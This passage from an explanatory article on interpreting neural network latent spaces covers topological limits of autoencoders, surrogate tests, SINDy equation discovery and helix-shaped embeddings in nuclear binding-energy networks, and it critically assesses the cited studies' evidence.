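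These guarantees don't extend to a two-dimensional plot of a larger latent space. Projecting 32 coordinates onto two is not invertible, and UMAP or t-SNE would add further distortions. If a latent vector follows a fixed rule of motion, its path can never cross itself, because each point has only one way forward. A crossing in the plot therefore usually means that the two moments differ in a coordinate the plot leaves out.

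### A circle that does not fit on a line

An encoder can also fail to be invertible because it has too few latent numbers for the shape of the data. For example, one angle describes the position of a pendulum that can swing over the top, but the possible angles form a circle. Any continuous encoder that maps this circle to a single number gives at least two different angles the same code.

To see why, compare the code of each angle with the code of the opposite angle, and call the difference $d$. Half a turn swaps the two angles, so $d$ changes sign. Because $d$ varies continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between, and there two opposite positions of the pendulum share a code. The decoder can output only one position for both. If the pendulum has length 1, the two positions are 2 apart, so the output must be wrong by at least 1 for one of them. This holds for any continuous encoder and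 decoder, regardless of network size or training time.

Kvalheim and Sontag prove the general version. Perfect encoding is possible only if the whole shape formed by the system's states fits into the latent space without tearing or overlapping. A circle needs two latent numbers. A double pendulum's position is described by two angles, which form the surface of a ring doughnut, so it needs three. With fewer latent numbers than the system has dimensions, perfect encoding is impossible even within a small region of the data, and the worst error in each region can't fall below a positive limit that depends on the region.

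The average error may not reveal the problem. A network can cut the circle at one angle, lay the rest out along the line, and confine the large errors to a narrow gap around the cut. If the gap contains 0.1% of the positions, it adds at most 0.004 to the mean squared error. Kvalheim and Sontag prove that if the latent space has as many dimensions as the system, some encoder and decoder can make the average error arbitrarily small.

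An autoencoder trained on a system that moves around a circle shows this in practice. The system has four fixed points, which are stable at 90° and 270° and unstable at 0° and 180°. The latent space was a single line. The trained encoder was one-to-one on all but about 1.6° of the circle, and the reconstructed motion was almost perfect except near the cut at 0°. But the latent line had only three of the four fixed points. The one at 0° was missing because the latent value kept changing there, although the real system would have stood still.

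A closed orbit can also disappear from the latent plot without any prediction error. A decoder can wrap an infinite line around the circle, so that the latent values 0, $2\pi$ and $4\pi$ all stand for the same angle. A pendulum that keeps swinging over the top then appears as a latent value that grows forever, and the plot shows no loop even though the motion is periodic. Kvalheim and Sontag prove that latent dynamics of this kind can follow certain systems for all time, provided the starting state is not in a small excluded region.

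Giving the network one or two extra latent dimensions and checking the largest errors as well as the average error would expose most problems of this kind. If the largest errors all lie close together in the data, the encoder has probably made a cut there.

### Comparing trajectories with matched surrogates

For time series, a null comparison needs surrogate data that match the real data in every property that could produce the pattern by itself. Shuffling the time points is not enough, because it destroys the smoothness and would make almost any slowly changing signal look special by comparison.

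The right surrogate depends on the suspected artefact. A random walk of the same length suits a path that drifts. A walk with a pull towards the centre, fitted to the data, suits a signal that fluctuates around an average. If timing differences could explain a loop, the surrogate neurons can all follow the same signal, each with a realistic delay. The researcher then runs the same PCA on the real and surrogate data and compares a measure chosen in advance, such as how closely the second lap of a loop follows the first.

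The ResNet-50 comparison worked well because it showed that the curves were uninformative and also identified the one feature that differed from a random walk, the extra variance in the first component. But a surrogate can rule out only the explanations built into it. A random walk without delays would not reveal that delays had caused a loop. Dyer and Kording warn that any result from these methods is "compatible with a large family of potential realities", and surrogates rule these out one at a time.

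### Measuring speed in the full latent space

Furman, Minati and Duch (2026), in *A Dynamical Microscope for Multivariate Oscillatory Signals*, try to avoid the distortions of two-dimensional plots by taking their main measurements in the autoencoder's full latent space. They tested the method on a simulated network of 30 oscillators. Every 10 seconds, the simulation switched between four patterns of connections:

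- global, in which every oscillator influences every other
- cluster, with dense connections inside groups and few between them
- sparse, with a few random connections
- ring, in which each oscillator influences its neighbour in one direction.

The researchers mixed the oscillators' signals into 30 noisy channels and trained an autoencoder with 32 latent variables, without telling it which pattern was active. On a UMAP plot, the trajectories for the four patterns overlapped heavily. In the full latent space, however, the active pattern accounted for 51% of the variation in average speed between short stretches of time, 52% of the variation in how widely the trajectory spread, and less than 1% of the variation in how winding it was.

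Using all 32 numbers avoids the errors of flattening the space, but speed still depends on the latent coordinates, as it does for the circle and the ellipse. Furman and colleagues write that using all 32 ensures "coordinate invariance", but their own tables give different speeds with and without standardising the latent space, a rescaling that loses no information.

| Connections | Speed, standardised | Speed, original |
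|---|---|---|
| Global | 4.14 | 0.145 |
| Cluster | 3.94 | 0.139 |
| Sparse | 3.45 | 0.152 |
| Ring | 3.26 | 0.167 |

The ring is the slowest pattern in one column and the fastest in the other. The paper attributes the different sizes of the numbers to standardisation and calls each ordering consistent within its own analysis. It says that the ring slows the system because influence can pass only between neighbours, and elsewhere that travelling waves around the ring cause bursts of rapid motion. Both explanations are plausible, but each accounts for a ranking that depends on the choice of units.

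The differences between patterns are probably real, because the motion differs between them in both versions. In the original coordinates, the patterns accounted for 21% of the variation in squared speed. But the study doesn't show that the autoencoder was necessary. It reports a single simulation and doesn't compare the results with speeds calculated directly from the 30 channels, which would have shown how much the latent space adds. The researchers say that PCA or another smooth set of coordinates could replace the autoencoder.

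### Sparse equations for the latent dynamics

SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) limits the choice of coordinates by requiring simple equations. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz introduced it for systems whose variables are already known. The user lists candidate terms, such as $z_1$, $z_2$, $z_1^2$ and $z_1z_2$, and the method searches for a few whose combination gives each variable's rate of change.

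Champion and colleagues combined it with an autoencoder, so that training finds the coordinates and the equations together. The training loss has four parts:

- the error in restoring the original state
- the difference between the system's real rate of change and the one that the equations predict after decoding
- the same difference measured in latent space
- the sum of the absolute sizes of the equations' coefficients, which pushes unnecessary ones to zero.

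The last part rules out most changes of coordinates, because bending or mixing the axes usually adds terms to the equations. But the equations for the circle and the ellipse above both have two terms, so counting terms can't separate them. The sum of absolute coefficients is 2 for the circle and 3.33 for the ellipse, so this penalty would favour the circle. Even then, the direction of the axes stays arbitrary, because turning the circle through any angle leaves its equations the same.

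Ding (2026), in *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification*, added a network that estimates the measurement noise and subtracts it first. The test was the Lorenz system, a three-variable model known for chaotic motion:

$$\dot x_1 = 10(x_2 - x_1), \qquad \dot x_2 = 28x_1 - x_2 - x_1x_3, \qquad \dot x_3 = x_1x_2 - \tfrac{8}{3}x_3$$

From noisy data, the method found

$$\dot z_1 = -9.97z_1 + 10.05z_2$$
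$$\dot z_2 = 27.51z_1 - 0.78z_2 - 5.32z_1z_3$$
$$\dot z_3 = -2.71z_3 + 5.53z_1z_2$$

These are exactly the right seven terms. The coefficients 5.32 and 5.53 should both have size 1, but a change of scale accounts for the difference. Both become 1 if $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the original variables scaled by 0.184 and $z_3$ is scaled by 0.188. The change of variables printed in the paper doesn't lead to the equations printed after it, but this rescaling works. The largest remaining error is in the coefficient 0.78, which should be 1.

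The properties that don't depend on coordinates agree well. Both systems have three fixed points, all unstable, and the positions of these points match to within about 1% after rescaling. A plot of the latent trajectory next to the Lorenz system's butterfly shape would be weaker evidence, because a reader can only judge by eye whether the two shapes are alike.

As the measurement noise rose from 5% to 15% of the signal, the error in the latent equations rose from 4.8% to 8.4%, and the error in the decoded rates of change rose from 8.1% to 15.8%. Ding chose the settings by hand, including the number of latent variables and the order of the candidate terms, and tested only one system. As the paper describes the data, the network received the three Lorenz variables themselves with added noise, so it didn't have to extract them from data such as video.

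A harder test would be a system whose true equations include a term missing from the list. The method would still return a sparse model, and the reader would have to check its predictions on new trajectories to discover that it was wrong.

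## Nuclear physics: a spiral in the embeddings, tested

Ordered variables other than time, such as the number of protons in a nucleus, can also trace smooth curves on a PCA plot. *From Neurons to Neutrons* trained a network on nuclear data, and PCA showed the network's embeddings of proton and neutron numbers as a spiral. Because PCA can produce waves from data that have none, the paper ran several checks on the spiral. A 2025 follow-up by members of the same research group made some of these checks more precise.

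### Binding energy and the mass formula

A nucleus has $Z$ protons and $N$ neutrons, or $A = Z + N$ particles in all. Its binding energy is the energy it would take to pull them all apart. Since the 1930s physicists have estimated it with the semi-empirical mass formula, which treats the nucleus as a drop of dense liquid:

$$E_B = a_V A - a_S A^{2/3} - a_C\frac{Z(Z-1)}{A^{1/3}} - a_A\frac{(N-Z)^2}{A} + \delta(N,Z)$$

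The constants come from fits to measured nuclei. The table gives the size of each term in MeV (millions of electronvolts) for two nuclei, using typical textbook constants.

| Term | Reason for it | Iron-56 | Lead-208 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Each particle attracts its near neighbours | +885 | +3,286 |
| Surface | Particles at the surface have fewer neighbours | −268 | −642 |
| Coulomb | Protons repel one another | −121 | −800 |
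| Asymmetry | Unequal numbers push particles into higher energy levels | −7 | −216 |
| Pairing | Like particles pair up, which favours even numbers | +2 | +1 |
| Total | | 491 | 1,629 |
| Measured | | 492 | 1,636 |

The formula leaves out shells, which is one reason its estimate for lead is too low. Protons and neutrons fill separate sets of energy shells, and a nucleus with full shells is unusually tightly bound. The numbers that fill a shell are called magic numbers: 2, 8, 20, 28, 50 and 82 for both kinds of particle, and 126 for neutrons. Lead-208 has 82 protons and 126 neutrons, so its shells are full for both.

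### Learned vectors in place of numbers

The network in *From Neurons to Neutrons* receives the proton number, the neutron number and the quantity to predict. Each input has an embedding that starts out random, so nothing in the input indicates that 51 lies between 50 and 52. The data cover 3,363 nuclei and up to ten quantities, including the binding energy, the charge radius and the separation energies (the energies needed to remove a single proton or neutron).

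The network is a small transformer whose attention the researchers fixed so that each of the three items attends equally to all three. An attention map would therefore show nine identical weights of one third. When attention was learned instead, training produced a qualitatively different solution. The findings therefore apply to the fixed-attention network, which the researchers preferred partly because its embeddings were easier to interpret.

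In the PCA plots, the embeddings form a spiral, or helix: they advance along the first component as the proton or neutron number rises, and circle around that axis in further components. When the network learned all the quantities together, another component separated even numbers from odd ones.

*NuCLR* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) had reported a similar spiral in an earlier version of the network. It described each turn as one nuclear shell, with the four largest magic numbers at peaks of one component, and left the explanation for later work. The 2024 paper instead linked the spiral to the mass formula's volume and asymmetry terms, and found a cleaner spiral in a network trained on binding energies calculated from that formula. The formula doesn't include shells, so the spiral doesn't need them. Shells would also make the turns unequal, because the gaps between the magic numbers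 28, 50, 82 and 126 are 22, 32 and 44.

### Moving the embeddings and watching the prediction

The simplest check was to keep only the first few principal components, set the others to zero and run the rest of the network. Those few recovered most of the accuracy on binding energy, so the plots show a part of the embedding that matters for that prediction. But a few slow waves can reproduce any smooth curve well, so this check would give much the same result whatever made the curve smooth.

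Another check, latent space topography, turns the plot into a map of the network's output.

1. Choose two principal components as axes and fix the others at their average values.
2. Lay a grid over the plane and convert each grid point back into a full embedding.
3. Use it in place of the proton embedding, with a fixed neutron number, and record the predicted binding energy.
4. Colour the plane by these predictions and draw the real embeddings on top.

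With 100 neutrons, the predicted energy rose steadily along the first component, as the volume term requires. The researchers then mapped the plane of the circle for a series of neutron numbers. For any neutron number, one proton number gives the highest binding energy per particle, and the energy falls off smoothly on either side. The proton embeddings for each neutron number must therefore form a continuous strip with that proton number at the peak. The strips overlap, so the whole sequence has to be continuous, and a helix fits such a sequence into a small space.

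These maps show how the network responds to a position, which an ordinary scatter plot can't. But most grid points are embeddings that never occurred in training, so the colours between the real points show how the network responds to unfamiliar inputs.

The most direct check altered the helix itself. The researchers fitted a helix to the embeddings. Measured from its own central axis, the point at step $t$ has the coordinates

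$$x = R\cos\theta, \qquad y = R\sin\theta, \qquad h = Pt, \qquad \text{with } \theta = 2\pi f t$$

where $R$ is the radius, $f$ the number of turns per step and $P$ sets the length along the axis. They changed one of these numbers at a time and looked at the predicted binding energy per particle, which forms an arc with its peak at the most tightly bound nucleus.

| Change to the helix | Effect on the predictions | Matching term |
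|---|---|---|
| Length up or down by 20% | All move up or down by about the same amount | Volume |
| Radius up or down by 50% | The arcs become sharper or flatter | Asymmetry |
| Two or three times as many turns | The arc repeats | None |

The fit covered only the part of the plot that looked most like a helix (40 to 120 neutrons and 25 to 80 protons). The paper's conclusion claims a full description of the network's algorithm, but the evidence seems to fit better with its appendix, which says that "the full picture is not completely clear yet".

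Richardson, Trifinopoulos and Williams (2025) made the test quantitative in *The DNA of nuclear models*. They trained a simplified network on binding energy alone, froze everything after the embeddings, and rescaled parts of the helix. Scaling the first component by some factor scaled the volume term in the predictions by the same factor, and scaling the radius did the same to the asymmetry term. A predicted effect size is easier to refute than a description of arcs as sharper or flatter.

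Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, show why such interventions are needed. They trained a one-layer attention model to report the largest number so far in a sequence, and its number embeddings formed a curve. Replacing a number's position along the curve's main direction with another number's mostly changed which item the model selected, while replacing the rest of the embedding changed which number it reported. A probe could also read a number's value accurately along a direction quite different from the one the model used for comparison. Neither the curve's shape nor the probe's success would have shown which part of the embedding did what.

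The nuclear studies have not compared the model's accuracy before and after its embeddings are moved exactly onto the fitted helix. That comparison would show how much the helix leaves out. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) fitted helices to language models' internal representations of numbers and compared each fit with a PCA baseline. The helix affected the output on all five of the paper's additional tasks but did worse than the baseline on three, which suggests that it missed some of the structure.

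### Other targets and smaller training sets

The spiral appeared only when the network was learning binding energy. The even-odd split was strongest with separation energies, which depend heavily on pairing. Networks trained only to return the proton and neutron numbers developed no particularly interesting structure.

Networks can order the numbers when trained on properties other than binding energy. Several targets produced some ordering, and *Optimizing artificial neural networks for dipole strength predictions in light nuclei* (2026) found it for a different nuclear property. The study trained 100 networks and averaged the distances between their proton-number embeddings, which makes sense because rotating a network's latent axes doesn't change these distances. Elements with similar proton numbers were generally close together, with scandium as the clearest exception.

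*From Neurons to Neutrons* also tested whether order and parity go with accuracy on held-out nuclei. It measured order by the share of neighbouring numbers that appear in the right order along the first component. For parity it used

$$R_P = \frac{2\,d(\text{even},\text{odd})}{d(\text{even},\text{even}) + d(\text{odd},\text{odd})}$$

where $d$ is the average distance between embeddings. A value of 1 means that parity makes no difference, and higher values mean that even and odd numbers lie apart. The researchers trained networks on 10% to 90% of the nuclei, with three random seeds for each fraction. Networks with more ordering and a larger parity split had lower errors on held-out nuclei. All of them fitted their training nuclei to within tens of keV (thousands of electronvolts), and the training error was unrelated to the ordering.

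This links structure to generalisation, but training on more nuclei could improve both independently. The published comparison groups networks by training fraction, which leaves nine points for each measure. Training networks from many more seeds at a single fraction would show whether the better-ordered ones still predict better with the same amount of data.

The held-out nuclei were also chosen at random, so most of them lay among the training nuclei. But physicists most need predictions for unstable nuclei that nobody has measured. According to *Advancing Nuclear Physics with Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), even newly measured nuclei are generally close to the older ones, and testing predictions for more distant nuclei remains difficult.

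### Hidden components and physical terms

The network's prediction is a linear function of its last hidden layer, so it can be written as a weighted sum of that layer's principal components. The researchers treated each component as a function of $Z$ and $N$ and compared it with terms from nuclear theory by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two functions are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. They report that the first component matches the volume term, the fifth matches a shell correction and the seventh matches the pairing term.

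The paper doesn't give a chance level for these matches. The mass formula has five terms and its refined version adds five more, so comparing all ten with just the first seven components gives 70 pairs. If the components were pure noise over 3,363 nuclei, the highest of the 70 similarities would usually be below 0.06. That baseline is too low, though, because many different functions of $Z$ and $N$ resemble one another.

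The volume match is the weakest of the three because nearly any component that grows with the size of the nucleus would match the volume term. If nuclei were spread evenly over all sizes, the volume and surface terms would have a similarity of 0.99. The volume and Coulomb terms would have a similarity of about 0.98 if $Z$ also rose in proportion to $A$.

The pairing match is more informative, because a smooth function would have near-zero similarity to a term that alternates between neighbouring nuclei. But a component that tracked only whether the proton number is even would still score about 0.71, because the pairing term is close to the average of a proton pattern and a neutron pattern. Showing that the component combines both patterns would require a score well above that.

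The shell component has steps like those of the shell correction. A suitable null comparison would be to recalculate the correction with the magic numbers moved, for example to 24, 44 and 75, and search for the best match again. If the real magic numbers gave a much better match than the false ones, the resemblance would be hard to dismiss.

Richardson and colleagues used fitting instead of matching. A fit with a stated error shows how much of the network's output a formula misses. In their simplified network, the sum of the first two components closely followed the mass formula, apart from shell effects, and the third component needed an extra term that depends on the difference between $Z$ and $N$. The sum of the remaining components was close to a function of $Z$ plus a function of $N$, with an error of about 0.1 MeV.

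### Could order alone produce the spiral?

PCA of embeddings of ordered items can produce waves much like phantom oscillations. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove that the principal components of simple embeddings of words such as months and years are sine waves if how often two of the words occur together depends only on the time between them. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends this result to other kinds of symmetry, such as those among musical chords. Proton numbers are also ordered, and binding energy changes fairly smoothly along them, so a curved plot is not surprising.

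The predictions changed in specific ways when the spiral changed, both with the altered helices and in the frozen-network tests. This rules out one version of the objection, that the spiral is a by-product of PCA that the network doesn't use.

Another version of the objection is that the network does use the spiral, but any ordered input with a smooth target would have produced one. The orderedness results can't answer this, because the objection already assumes an ordered input. Comparing targets helps only a little. Binding energy follows a strong smooth trend, while separation energies jump with parity and at shell closures, so the spiral could depend on the target's smoothness rather than on the asymmetry term.

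An appendix to *From Neurons to Neutrons* gives the best evidence against this version. Without weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters, the embeddings still formed a continuous curve but not a helix, and this held across random seeds. Accuracy on held-out nuclei was somewhat comparable, so the network doesn't need a helix to predict well. The helix seems to be an efficient way of storing the information when training penalizes large embeddings.

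Richardson and colleagues explain why a helix is economical. The asymmetry term contains $(Z-N)^2$, which stays the same if both numbers rise by the same amount, so the network can reuse one arrangement all along the axis. Suppose that $Z$ and $N$ lie on circles of radius $\rho$ at angles $\omega Z$ and $\omega N$. The dot product of their positions is

$$\rho^2\cos\left(\omega(Z-N)\right) \approx \rho^2\left(1 - \frac{\omega^2(Z-N)^2}{2}\right)$$

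for small differences. The network has no attention to calculate dot products, but its layers can build something similar from sums and nonlinear steps.

The explanation also predicts how tightly the helix should wind. If each element has 31 isotopes (versions with different numbers of neutrons), one turn every 31 steps gives each isotope its own angle. The helix would then turn about two and a half times over 80 neutron numbers, and two of its components would have the same frequency. The first three components of a long random walk instead go through half a cycle, one cycle and one and a half cycles.

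To test the explanation, Richardson and colleagues trained a network on simulated energies that contained only the volume and asymmetry terms, and got a nearly symmetric pair of helices, one for protons and one for neutrons. These two terms are enough to produce the pattern, but the test doesn't show that the asymmetry term is necessary. Replacing it with the surface term and training again would test that. If the explanation is right, halving the number of simulated isotopes should double the number of turns.

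The two explanations are partly compatible. Karkada and colleagues' waves come from a symmetry under shifts along a scale, and the asymmetry term has a symmetry of this kind. The helix may be a general result of such a symmetry, which in this case may come from nuclear physics.

Smoothness can't explain the even-odd split, because it would draw neighbouring numbers together, while the split separates each number from its neighbours and moves it closer to the numbers two steps away. The split is therefore the feature of the plot that most clearly reflects nuclear physics, although it is much less eye-catching than the spiral.

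### Known physics, and a forgotten result

The researchers knew the mass formula and the shell model before they examined the network. This gave them a known answer to test against, but also a list of patterns to look for. The earlier reading of the spiral as shells shows how easily people can explain a pattern with physics they already know. In a field without an established theory, nobody would know which terms to compare with the components.

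*From Neurons to Neutrons* did try to get a new formula out of the network. It used symbolic regression, which searches through combinations of simple functions, to describe two of the hidden components, and then fitted these to measured binding energies:

$$E_B = c_1 + c_2\,(0.97)^N + c_3\,(0.09 - 10^{-6}Z^2)\,(A + 2.5\sin\theta), \qquad \theta = 0.2Z - 0.13N + 0.25$$

The constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ come from the fit. The typical error was about 4,600 keV, compared with 8,000 keV for the mass formula on the same nuclei. That baseline looks weak, because Kitouni and colleagues had put the mass formula's error at about 3,000 keV, and Richardson and colleagues give the same figure after fitting its constants. Those two studies leave out some of the lightest nuclei, which may explain part of the difference. *Kolmogorov-Arnold networks in nuclear binding energy prediction* (2024) used a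 different type of network to obtain a formula with an error of 4,200 keV for nuclei with even numbers of protons and neutrons.

So the new formula is probably no better than the one physicists already had, and it is harder to interpret. But it outperformed formulas with the same number of constants that symbolic regression found directly from the data, so the hidden components made the search easier.

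The follow-up came closer to a discovery, because the network's smaller components contained a pattern that, Richardson and colleagues write, physicists seem to have forgotten until it turned up there. In 1969 Jaffe and collaborators had noticed that the corrections to a smooth mass formula are roughly a sum of one function of $Z$ and one function of $N$. This pattern implies that a nucleus has most in common with nuclei that share its proton number or its neutron number, even if others are nearer on the chart.

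They tested this without a neural network by correcting each prediction of WS4 using that model's errors on neighbouring nuclei. They consider WS4 the most accurate conventional mass model, and its typical error is 279 keV.

| Neighbours used for the correction | Error (keV) |
|---|---|
| None | 279 |
| Nearest with the same $Z$ or $N$ | 175 |
| Two steps away with the same $Z$ or $N$ | 186 |
| Nearest on the diagonals | 277 |

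The diagonal neighbours hardly helped, even though they are closer than those two steps away. A more elaborate version of the correction reduced the error to 115 keV. A pattern found inside a network led to a testable prediction about nuclei, and the result is useful even without running the network.

*Physics-structured cooperative neural network for baseline-free nuclear mass modeling* (Zai, Cheng and Zhang, 2026) later built a similar sum into a network from the start. Its model adds one learned number for each $Z$ and one for each $N$ to a smooth trend and two other corrections. These learned numbers showed kinks at the major magic numbers. Training fixes only the total, so a straight-line trend could move from one part of the model to another without changing any prediction. The kinks would stay in place, so they are safer to interpret than the overall slope.

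The sum is only an approximation, and it works best over small regions. Jaffe's argument starts from the Garvey-Kelson relations, in which the binding energies of certain groups of nearby nuclei almost cancel. Bentley, Fiorito and colleagues (2026), in *Combined Garvey Kelson Relations for Mass Determinations and Machine Learning*, caution that these relations "do not broadly sum to zero", although researchers sometimes assume they do. Richardson and colleagues' corrected model had an error of 94 keV for nuclei with at least 20 of their 24 nearest neighbours measured, but 207 keV for those with ten or fewer. That is still well below WS4's 391 keV for the same nuclei, but the correction is least accurate at the edge of the measured region.
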